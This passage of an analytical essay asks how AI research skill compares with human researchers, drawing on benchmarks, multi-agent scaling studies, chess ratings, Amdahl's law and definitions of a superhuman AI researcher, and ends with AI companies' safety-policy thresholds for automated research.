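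Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the human figure is similarly uncertain. A gap of 17 points is still unlikely to be chance alone, but it may come largely from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 right, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

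Unlike the models, the researchers also had help from a colleague. They spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it. Before the discussion, they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, counting answers at every level of confidence. TASTE therefore compares models with researchers who have discussed a question and are confident in their answer. Even so, Fable 5 is probably worse than the median of the ten researchers at predicting what their colleagues will think.

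A more basic limitation is that TASTE could not show that an AI or a person has better taste than the raters, because the highest score goes to whoever best predicts the raters' opinions. The raters have at most four years of experience. If a top researcher saw that a proposal popular with them was bound to fail, the benchmark would count that judgement as wrong.

Later events could provide a standard that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. An experiment with models from late 2025 used 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, and its standard was how quickly each paper had gathered citations. The models read a summary of each paper's main idea and repeatedly chose between two papers, and these choices were used to rank the papers, much as game results are used to rank chess players. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citations poorly. Gemini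 2.5 Pro did better after reading the papers' introductions and methods, with a correlation of 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results too.

No humans took this test, so the poor scores don't show that the models are worse than people at it. It may be very hard to tell from a short summary which papers will be cited quickly, particularly when all of them had received at least 20 citations. Citation speed also depends on fame and fashion, as the evidence on scientific careers shows, so a model that learned to predict it perfectly might only have learned which topics were about to become popular.

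### Mathematical problems and proofs

On FrontierMath, the best AIs now solve a much larger share of the problems than teams of experts and exceptional students did in four and a half hours, so the AIs are probably better than the median mathematician at such problems. Comparing the AIs with top mathematicians is harder, because top mathematicians might have solved many more problems if given several days.

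When a mathematician and an AI prove a new theorem together, we also have to ask how much the AI contributed. Suppose the best mathematicians had already tried and failed to prove the theorem. If the AI could have proved it with guidance from a median mathematician, or with no guidance, the AI itself surpasses the best mathematicians. If it needed a top mathematician to choose the approach, it may be better than any human at carrying out the argument but worse than top mathematicians at choosing an approach.

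The computer check can't settle this, because it shows only that the theorem is true and that every step follows. It doesn't show where the proof came from, how many wrong approaches came first, or how much other mathematicians can learn from the result. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the original proof and less than three days to read the shorter one.

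A proof of a famous conjecture is also weak evidence that an AI can choose good problems, because someone else posed the question and mathematicians already agree that it is worth answering. An AI would show this ability by posing a question that mathematicians still wanted to answer a century later.

Choosing an approach to a proof takes taste too, but mistakes matter less because an agent can try thousands of ideas and use a proof checker to find out with certainty whether one has worked. An AI researcher who picks the wrong direction may use months of computing time and still not know whether the idea or the experiment was at fault.

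### Where this puts AI on the scale

| Task | People in the comparison | Position of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | One skilled researcher, estimated | Probably above the top |
| Assigned tasks of two to four hours | Estimated working times only | Probably below the median in reliability |
| Reducing deception in a model | Six researchers, no revisions | Far above the average, slightly above the best |
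| Choosing a next step | Researchers at moments when they went astray | Unclear |
| Judging proposals | Ten researchers, after discussion | Probably below the median |
| Designing evaluations | METR's researchers | Below the median |
| Solving set mathematics problems | Teams of experts and students with four and a half hours | Probably above the median, unclear against the top |

Newer models have overtaken those used in several of these tests, so some of the low positions may be out of date. But the age of the models doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. Mythos Preview had its 52-fold speedup in April, and METR's staff rejected the AI-designed evaluations in November.

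People can be uneven as well. Suppose coding and taste correlate at 0.5 among all AI researchers and both follow a normal curve. Of people who match the best of 1,000 at coding, about one in 27 would have below-median taste. That combination is unusual in a person but normal among AIs, and the way companies train AIs may explain why. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because judging the choice may take months and people may still dispute the result.

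Anthropic argues that AIs' weakness in research taste may not matter much, because breakthrough ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A company that agrees would give execution most of the weight and could already rank its best AI above its median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected taste to become the bottleneck once AIs do the coding, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. If they are right, an AI that perfectly carries out a badly chosen experiment still wastes computing power, and the same AI would rank below the median researcher on the same test results.

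## Whether more copies and more speed can replace better researchers

An AI that is worse than a top researcher might still achieve more, because a company can make thousands of copies of it and run each one faster than a person works. In Anthropic's study of deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the best human researcher made one. To put such an AI on the same scale as people, forecasters need to know how much extra speed, or how many extra copies, would make up for a given gap in quality.

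### The forecasters' rates

AI 2027's definition of the SAR required skill, speed and copies together. For a company with 1,000 researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland required 30,000 copies, each doing the best researcher's tasks 30 times as fast. If speed and copies multiply, that is the labour of 900,000 top researchers. An AI as good as the best researcher but only ten times as fast did not count. The December 2025 definition drops the speed and copy requirements, so it comes closer to describing skill alone, although the AI's computing budget still limits how many copies can work.

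Speed is worth more than the same multiple of copies. Someone who works 30 times as fast can do the jobs of 30 colleagues one after another, but 30 colleagues can't finish a proof in a thirtieth of the time if each step depends on the one before. For coding, the AI Futures Project estimates that, with Kokotajlo's settings, a given speedup is worth roughly the square of that number in parallel labour. A hundred times as many programmers would then get as much done as the original staff working ten times as fast, and the SAR's 30-fold increase in copies adds only a 5.5-fold speedup.

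Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings three times the copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 SDs of quality. A company gets all three together, so the figures are not an exchange rate between them, though it could choose a different mix. In the Redwood Research essay, he starts from 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, or a million researchers' worth of labour. Faster thinking accounts for only a factor of five in that speed. The rest comes from working around the clock, better coordination and switching to cheaper models for easy steps. After six tenfold increases, there are 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. He includes extra copies because some work benefits from more workers but gains little from more intelligence.

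Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a true exchange rate, converting every improvement in AI researchers into a number of extra parallel workers. In Tom Davidson's round-number illustration, making researchers one standard deviation (SD) better helps as much as tripling their number, and either change makes research go 1.5 times as fast. The model applies the same rate to every further SD, so a genius who speeds up research tenfold is 5.7 SDs above average and equals about 510 average researchers.

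Davidson doesn't believe that 510 average researchers, or any number of them, could do what the genius does. He says the model unrealistically assumes that quality converts into parallel workers and that adding workers keeps helping without limit. He hopes these errors roughly cancel, because most of the model's "workers" stand for quality, which he expects to keep helping.

That defence is reasonable as long as the growth is mostly in quality, but it fails for extra copies of an unchanged AI. If a company ran 1,000 times as many copies, then under the same rule research would be 13 times as fast, the same speedup as a 6.3 SD gain in quality.

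The rate is also hard to estimate. Davidson had assumed that ten times the effective training compute makes AI researchers four times as productive. When he recalculated the figure from AI 2027's survey and Greenblatt's estimates, he got only 2.2 times. Together with his other assumptions, the lower figure implied that an AI company should prefer doubling its number of copies to doubling its training compute, a conclusion he thought was probably wrong. The AI Futures Project avoids the conversion and models taste directly, calling parallel workers a "much less natural unit".

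### Taste as the best of many draws

*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of working notes for a simulation of AI research, describes a simple model of research taste. The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, whose benefits and required working time are drawn from lognormal distributions. A research team with taste *T* considers *T* of them at random and runs the one with the highest expected benefit per unit of working time, so a team with taste 1 picks at random and a team with taste 100 runs the best of 100.

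How much a high *T* helps depends on how much ideas differ. For normally distributed quality with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the expected best of *N* draws as roughly

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

when *N* is large. The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. To compare this with lognormal quality, suppose that an idea one SD above the median is worth twice the median idea under both distributions. Each further SD adds another median idea's worth under the normal distribution, and doubles the value again under the lognormal.

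| Ideas drawn | Typical best, normal | Typical best, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.8 | 28 |

The forecasters' top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median one. If the median researcher picks blindly, the top researcher has a taste of about 30 under the lognormal distribution and about 510 under the normal. On a logarithmic scale, the SIAR is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median. That puts it at 64 times the median, and reaching that level would take about 700 million lognormal draws. The simulation's pool has only 10,000 experiments, and the best of them is typically worth 14 median ones, so no amount of searching the pool would produce a SIAR.

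The model is also inconsistent with a constant exchange rate between numbers and quality. It takes 4 draws to find an idea one SD above the median, 30 for two SDs, 510 for three and 22,000 for four. At Davidson's illustrative rate, a factor of three per SD, the numbers would be 3, 9, 27 and 81. The two series need not match, because his SDs describe researchers and the model's describe ideas. But numbers become a worse substitute for quality with each added SD in the model, while the tradeoff stays constant at Davidson's rate.

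Thirty researchers who each suggest a random idea can match one researcher with a taste of 30, provided that someone recognises the best suggestion. In the simulation, teams can do this because they know the expected benefit of every experiment they look at. Real judges are much worse at it. On the TASTE benchmark, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the raters 60% of the time, and human researchers about 77%.

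Suppose two judges identify the more valuable of two random ideas at those rates, 60% and 77% of the time, and each picks a favourite from 100 ideas whose values are lognormally distributed. The 60% judge's favourite is typically worth 1.7 times as much as the median idea, and a perfect judge could do as well choosing from three ideas. The 77% judge's favourite is worth 3.6 times the median, equivalent to a perfect choice from about 20. Both results probably overstate how well the judges would do, because ordinary pairs are harder to judge than those in TASTE.

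A company could do without a judge by running all 100 experiments, but that takes 100 times the computing power, which taste is supposed to save. Copies of one AI also tend to have similar ideas. If their ideas correlate at 0.75, the best of 100 is about 1.25 SDs above that AI's usual level, compared with 2.5 SDs for independent ideas.

### What happens when AIs work in large numbers

Wang and colleagues chose 12 tasks, ranging from writing fast chip code to formalising mathematics. A computer can score every attempt at these tasks, so picking the best one takes no research taste. They ran many agents based on Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, for 12 hours. Even on these tasks, the gains from adding agents shrank quickly. Fifty independent agents achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

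For such tasks, their formula gives the improvement in quality needed to make up for having fewer agents. A budget that could buy 200 cheap agents is better spent on 20 that cost ten times as much if the expensive ones score at least 0.88 SDs higher on average. The required advantage shrinks as the budget grows. It is about 1.5 SDs when choosing one expensive agent over ten cheap ones, and half an SD when the budget could buy a million cheap agents.

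Many cheap agents can still beat a few agents based on a stronger model. In formalising Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, eight teams of ten Qwen agents scored 52.0 points, while five agents based on the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol scored 47.9 at the same total price. The Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks that allowed this comparison. GPT-5.6-sol's results varied little from run to run, so running it more times added little.

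How the agents worked together mattered as much as how many there were. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. A single team also did worse with 100 members than with 64. The researchers suggest that large groups tend to converge on one solution.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that small teams were more likely to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this, and the same people did less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams. Adding people therefore changes the kind of research a team produces, which a single exchange rate between the number and quality of researchers would not capture.

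Wang and colleagues found that adding a second agent helped more than doubling the time on a machine-learning task. Extending one agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. In theory, one agent with twice the time can do everything two agents would have done, but it may settle on one approach and keep polishing it. Running such an agent at twice the speed would produce the same result sooner, but not a much better result by the deadline.

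Some work is easier to divide among many copies. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5.6-sol rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. One agent's version of pandoc, a document converter, passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 after that.

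The same runs allow a rough estimate of how many more copies it takes to match a gain in speed. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30% of the pandoc tests, and 128 agents took 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents therefore worked three times as fast, close to the 2.8 times that Davidson's illustrative rate would give. The agreement may be luck, because the tests were checked only every half hour. Rebuilding a program whose behaviour is already known also requires far less taste than research does.

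*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports no gain from running four agents in parallel to improve the training of a small language model, a task closer to AI research. Four agents did help on the three other tasks, with a 21% gain on a programming contest problem.

Formulas fitted to such results can hide how little anyone knows about very large numbers. *AIRA_2* (2026) models the performance of AI research agents as

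*P*(*N*, *t*) = 100*g* / (*g* + 1), with *g* = *α* log(*γt* + 1) log(*βN* + 1),

where *N* is the number of agents, *t* is time and the Greek letters are constants. The researchers required in advance that returns diminish and that *P* approach 100 as *N* grows, whatever the time limit. Under this formula, enough agents can do anything in a minute. It may be useful for dividing a budget between agents and hours, but it can't be evidence that numbers can replace everything else, because its designers put that in.

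Better agents also seem to gain less from working together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found diminishing returns from coordination once a single agent was good enough, and errors spread further when no central agent checked the work. Using a good judge to combine separate attempts helps more reliably. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) had a stronger model combine eight attempts by a weaker one. On one research benchmark, the stronger model got more questions right than the weaker model had across all eight attempts combined. It must therefore have used its own ability to answer some questions that the weaker model missed every time, and more copies of the weaker model might never have answered them.

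### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used far more agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that worked on different versions of the problem and could send messages within their group. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the whole effort began. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

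If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work. The frictionless problem took about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half years. But we can't work out from either number how many weaker researchers equal a better one. The agents ran on a new model that OpenAI described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched them to an even better version during the run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that nobody tried a single agent on the problem. Nobody reported trying 10,000 agents based on an older model either, so we don't know how much of the result came from better agents and how much from having more of them.

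People also supplied some of the quality. OpenAI's researchers decided which problem deserved more agents, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used an AI tool to pass the most useful insights between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the work relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who had departed radically from the computer-based methods most others used. This fits the pattern of a small team finding a direction and a large one developing it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had also drawn on his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says it did not access their data but can't rule out that de-identified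 data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### Which problems have an exchange rate

More attempts can make up for less ability when the weaker researcher has some chance of success and anyone can easily recognise a success. Suppose a top researcher solves half the problems of a certain kind, and an AI has a 1% chance of solving each one per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the AI needs 69 per problem to match the top researcher. If its chance is one in a million, it needs about 690,000. Proofs, fast code and other work that a computer can score come closest to meeting these conditions, but the number of attempts needed varies by problem.

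If the solution needs an idea the AI never has, its chance of success is zero and no number of copies is enough. We can't tell from failed attempts alone whether a problem is impossible for the AI or just difficult. After 1,000 independent failures, the chance per attempt is probably below 0.3%, so matching the top researcher would probably take at least 230 attempts, but the number could be a million or infinite. Forecasters who use a constant exchange rate assume that the chance is never zero.

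In large engineering projects, extra copies can substitute for extra speed at some rate, as long as the work can be divided further. There is no stable rate for choosing a research direction, because success is so hard to recognise. Extra copies can propose more directions, but the value of those proposals depends on the taste of whoever chooses between them, so a company whose AIs have poor taste might gain more from one good human judge than from another 10,000 copies.

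## Whether the scale continues above the best human

The forecasters assume that each SD multiplies research value by the same factor above the human range as within it. If so, in a company of 1,000 whose top researcher is worth 3.7 median researchers, a SIAR would be about 9.3 SDs above the median and worth 51 median researchers. Nobody has observed how research value changes over the upper two thirds of that 9.3-SD range.

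In a discussion with the model's developers, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, said he had "no idea" whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. Eli Lifland replied that the survey of 12 people had found about the same log value per SD near the top as over the whole range from median to top (a ratio of 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed company size), though he advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". He added that the model puts an upper limit on research taste, so taste grows almost exponentially around the human range and more slowly beyond it.

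### Ceilings that the survey can't detect

Bacteria in a dish grow similarly, doubling at a steady rate while food is plentiful, then more and more slowly as it runs out. If research taste follows this kind of S-shaped curve, with the median researcher at 1 and the top researcher at 3.7, we can calculate the ratio a perfectly accurate survey would find for different ceilings.

| Ceiling, in median researchers | Ratio in a perfect survey | Worth at 9.27 SDs, in median researchers |
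|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 9 |

An AI at the SIAR mark is worth 51 medians if there is no ceiling and 16 if there is a ceiling of 20, but the survey ratio differs by only 0.03 between the two cases. Changing the assumed company size from 1,000 to 100 moved the real survey's ratio by twice as much. More survey answers would do little to show whether there is a ceiling, because all the respondents' colleagues are on the early part of the curve, where a ceiling has little effect.

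In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AIs at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the top humans at selecting experiments. Their reasons were that they saw no sharply diminishing returns near the top of the human range, and no reason to believe that humans are near the limits of intelligence. The first reason is weak, since returns among humans would look almost the same if ability were capped at 100 times the median as if it had no cap.

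They also drew an analogy with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, the best possible human might be about as far above today's geniuses as the geniuses are above their more normal peers. The simplest version of the rule assumes we observe a thing at a random point in its life, which gives a one-in-three chance that its remaining life is at least twice its present age. Applied to research skill, this gives a one-in-three chance that the scale extends two more such gaps, as the SIAR requires.

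But the best human's place on the scale isn't random. It depends on the size of the population and the limits of the human brain, and neither is evidence of what a machine could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland called the argument highly speculative and were confident only that the scale probably doesn't end exactly at the best person measured so far, which is compatible with every ceiling in the table.

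### Untouched ideas

Value per SD could also be larger above the human range, because nobody has yet had the ideas that only a better researcher could find. Suppose a field has 100 good ideas at each level of difficulty, and people have already found 95 of those at the highest level they can reach. An AI as good as the best of these people could find only the remaining five. A slightly better AI that can reach the next level could find those five and 100 more, or 21 times as many.

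Only the first AI to reach a new level of ability gets this advantage. A second AI of the same ability would find most of the discoveries at that level already made, and the first would have to reach a higher level to repeat its success. If the argument is right, each improvement should therefore produce a burst of discoveries. If AIs improved quickly, these bursts would be hard to distinguish from a permanently higher value per SD. The argument also depends on the harder ideas being as numerous and as useful as the easier ones.

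Kokotajlo and Lifland considered a more extreme possibility, that AIs will eventually make discoveries that humanity never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. For such discoveries, the AIs' speed relative to unaided humans is infinite. The forecasters weren't sure how to handle this, but suggested reading a progress multiplier of 1,000,000 as a loose average over fields where AIs are 1,000 times as fast and fields where the ratio is infinite. But an ordinary average that includes infinity is infinite, so a number like this doesn't measure anything.

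Greenblatt guesses that the best Go program one could build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If this is right, skill can keep rising beyond the range of human variation, but that doesn't show how much the extra skill is worth. Redwood Research warns that an AI 6 SDs better than the best human might not be much more useful in some fields, and that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range without any sign of this within it. It suggests comparing people about 2 SDs above average with the very best. In AI research that gap seems large, so returns probably don't collapse immediately beyond the human range.

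### Limits from the task, from luck and from biology

Some tasks have a maximum score. In ImageNet, a test of recognising what photographs show, each participant gets five guesses per image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people had a median score of 81%, while the better of two trained annotators scored 94.9%. To beat the better annotator by twice that gap in percentage points, an AI would have to recognise 123% of the images. If the gap is measured in the logarithm of the odds, the AI would need 99.7%, which is possible in principle, though some photographs may be too ambiguous for anyone to score that high.

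In research, luck limits what good judgement can achieve. In the simulated pool of 10,000 experiments, the best is typically worth 14 times the median. If half of the variance in log value is impossible to foresee before running the experiments, even a perfect judge's pick would typically be worth only about 6.5 times the median. A better researcher could still do more by learning to foresee more of the variation, or by inventing experiments that weren't in the pool.

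Differences among humans are also a poor guide to ability beyond the human range. One of Redwood Research's rougher comparisons uses brain size. An SD of brain size is about 12% more volume and goes with roughly 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold larger brain is about 20 such steps, which suggests a gain of 6 SDs of IQ. But a brain 5 SDs above average in size is only about 1.8 times the average volume, so the comparison extends the relation far beyond the human range it was based on. Greenblatt gave it little weight.

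### Chess above human level

Chess players and programs both have ratings, so we can see what happened when machines passed the best human. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the highest human rating was Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, and the best engine had 3558 in July 2020. Under the Elo formula, an engine that leads by 676 rating points should score 98 points in 100 games. If Carlsen never won, that would be about four draws and 96 losses for him. However, the two ratings come from separate lists, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

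Chess engines improved at least as fast after passing the best human as before. Their ratings rose from about 800 points in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then by 47 points a year until 2020. The 1957 figure has no clear source, but an error of 200 points would change the earlier rate by only 4 points a year.

Even so, the best engine of 2020 was only halfway to the chess equivalent of a SIAR. Professional level starts at about 2200 on the usual scale, so Carlsen's lead over a player at that level was 682 points, almost the same as the engine's lead over Carlsen. The equivalent of a SIAR would need twice that lead over Carlsen, which means a rating of 4246, and would have to beat the 2020 engine about as thoroughly as that engine would beat Carlsen.

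Draws may make this impossible. A draw gives each player half a point, and chess experts generally believe that perfect play by both sides leads to one. Suppose the 2020 engine drew half of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points and a rating of about 3750. If the engine drew nine games out of ten and lost the tenth, the lead would be only 35 points. AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound to chess performance, but a player close to perfect play could eliminate most of its remaining mistakes and gain very few points.

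Research, like chess, rewards seeing further ahead than other people, and there is no obvious reason for humans to be near the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that Carlsen would not match the top chess engines even after studying chess for billions of years. People can also learn from better machines. Carlsen called the program AlphaZero a hero, and AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher because of chess AI. If researchers learn from AIs in the same way, the top researcher will improve too, and the SIAR mark will move.

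Chess is good evidence that skill can rise far above the best human, but it provides no way to convert the extra skill into research value. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, while a researcher may wait weeks for an experiment with an ambiguous result. A small advantage in one move can also decide a chess game, whereas a slightly better experiment usually teaches us only slightly more. Research has no equivalent of a draw either, since a better training method is still better if a rival's method is nearly as good.

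### Why progress can lag behind skill

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that even very capable AIs would not speed up research as much as the forecast assumed, by factors of up to 2,000. Amdahl's law comes from computing. If AIs do a fraction *f* of the work in no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f*).

In the comments, the essay's author gave the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of AI research. If AIs are no better than people at ten of them, at least 1% of the work gets no faster, and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

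Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AIs can't speed it up, research would still progress about ten times as fast if AIs chose experiments that were ten times as valuable. The essay replies that AI research involves far more than choosing and running experiments, and that AIs will probably develop good judgement about experiments late.

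Greenblatt pointed out that the example conflicts with AI 2027's definition of the SAR, which must do the best researcher's job 30 times as fast. If it is only as good as people at the ten hardest activities but does them 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. He also described a case in pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, should make progress more than 1,000 times as fast.

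The essay's author agreed that the Amdahl's law argument had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but still thought the forecast allowed too little time to build an AI with such broad abilities. The remaining objection is about when a SAR arrives rather than how much it speeds up research. Greenblatt's figure of 3,000 also depends on the 30-fold speed, which the newer definition of the SAR no longer requires.

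Greenblatt considered scarce computing power the more serious limit. In an informal poll for AI 2027, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research depends more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. By that estimate, researchers who think 30 times as fast would make progress only about 7 times as fast, because they would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought.

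Better taste can get around this limit by making each experiment more valuable. In the same discussion, Greenblatt guessed that an AI company's best employee is 10 times better at using computing power than its median employee, so an AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 100 times better than that employee. He thought this extrapolation was reasonable because returns don't seem to slow down within the human range, but that evidence is consistent with both a ceiling at 100 times the median and no ceiling.

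Computing power may also limit how much an AI's taste can improve. Another commenter on the essay argued that to choose better experiments, an AI must see the results of many more experiments, learn more from each one, or think much longer about what it already knows. More experiments require more computing power, and the commenter expected longer thinking to bring strongly diminishing returns. An AI that learned more from each experiment could still improve its taste with a fixed amount of computing power.

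Research output can grow enormously even if no AI has better taste than the top human. Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies Amdahl's law strictly, never reaches full automation, and leaves out research taste. In most of its simulations, research output still rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Computing power contributes more to this growth than labour does. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of the work multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only about 2.6. A 1,000-fold increase in output would therefore be poor evidence that a SIAR had arrived.

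### How fast AIs have crossed the human range

The AI Futures Model's estimate of how fast research taste improves depends on how quickly AIs cross the human range. The forecasters based this speed on various past measures, then assumed that taste keeps improving at a similar rate above the human range, up to the limit.

AIs have taken very different lengths of time to cross the range of human performance. Chess programs needed about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. Go programs took more than 30 years to do the same, finishing in 2017, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. On ImageNet, AIs went from the level of an untrained person to slightly better than the trained annotator in three years, from 2012 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that systems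 for detecting eye damage caused by diabetes took about ten years just to go from slightly below expert level to expert level.

These times cover different ranges of skill. The SIAR definition starts from a median professional, not a beginner. At 43 points a year, a chess engine would have needed about 16 years to get from a rating of 2200 to Carlsen's 2882. Only two annotators represented the experts on ImageNet, so the range there might be much wider if people trained for it as seriously as they train for chess.

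The starting date matters too. People began writing chess programs in the 1950s, when computers were extremely slow, so they spent much of the 49 years waiting for better hardware. Redwood Research estimates from the learning curve of one version of AlphaGo Zero that it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human Go player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run. Effective compute is therefore a better unit than years, though Greenblatt cautions that comparing moments within one run can make progress look misleadingly fast.

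In research, it is hard to identify even when an AI passes the median human or the top researcher. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single index with four separate skill scales because people and AI models do well on different tests. An AI could pass the top researcher on one scale before it reached the median human on another.

The crossing time has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, and a top researcher has 3.7 times the median's taste. If AIs take one year to get from the median to the top, each tenfold increase in effective compute triples their taste. If they take three years, each tenfold increase multiplies their taste by only 1.45.

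In AI 2027's model, each doubling of the speedup from AI help took about 70% as long as the previous one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found acceleration this rapid in only 17% of its simulations when research taste alone improved. It attributes most of the difference from AI 2027 to its new estimate of how quickly taste improves.

That estimate is less certain above the best human, because progress beyond that point has differed between tasks. Chess engines kept gaining rating points at about the same pace after 2006, but AI Impacts found that progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015. By then, AIs made errors on less than 5% of the images and had little room left to improve.

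## How to define and detect a superhuman AI researcher

Forecasters can define a superhuman AI researcher without doubling any gap. They can ask what share of human researchers the AI beats, whether it beats the best person at every research task, whether it could replace a company's researchers, or how much it speeds up the field. Each definition needs different evidence, and an AI can meet one years before another.

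### Ranks, tasks, replacement and speed

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AIs by how they compare with skilled adults. A "Competent" AI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone.

Such a ladder needs only ranks, so it avoids the problem of units, but it doesn't distinguish levels above the best human. An AI slightly better than the top researcher and a SIAR are both "Superhuman". The ladder is also coarse near the top of the human range. In a company of 1,000, a Virtuoso only has to match about the tenth-best researcher. If the top researcher is worth 3.7 median researchers and researchers' value is lognormally distributed, the tenth-best is worth about 2.7.

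A stricter standard is to beat the best person at every task. The AI Futures Project has a similar milestone for general ability, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The stricter standard avoids having to choose weights for the tasks, but probably no human researcher would meet it, since the person who designs the best experiments is rarely also the best at fixing computing clusters. Testing errors also add up. If an AI is better than the best person at 60 research tasks, and each test confirms this 95% of the time, it would pass all 60 tests only about 5% of the time.

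A more practical standard is replacement, meaning that a project wouldn't slow down if all its human researchers left. The project's own work determines how much each skill counts, and it doesn't matter whether the AI works as people do. A company is unlikely to run the full experiment, but it could send randomly chosen teams on leave for a month, which would reveal tasks that AIs can't do. A month is too short to reveal a loss of direction, however. When star life scientists died, their co-authors' output clearly fell only after three or four years.

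Forecasters ultimately want to know how much the whole field speeds up, and they can estimate this without comparing an AI to any person. But a speedup is only indirect evidence of skill. A company could double its pace with faster coding, more chips or thousands of copies of a mediocre AI, even if none of its AIs could choose a good experiment.

### What the companies have promised to watch for

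Three leading AI companies use some of these definitions in their safety policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can meet in two ways. One is for its models to become good enough to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".

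The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares this rate with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

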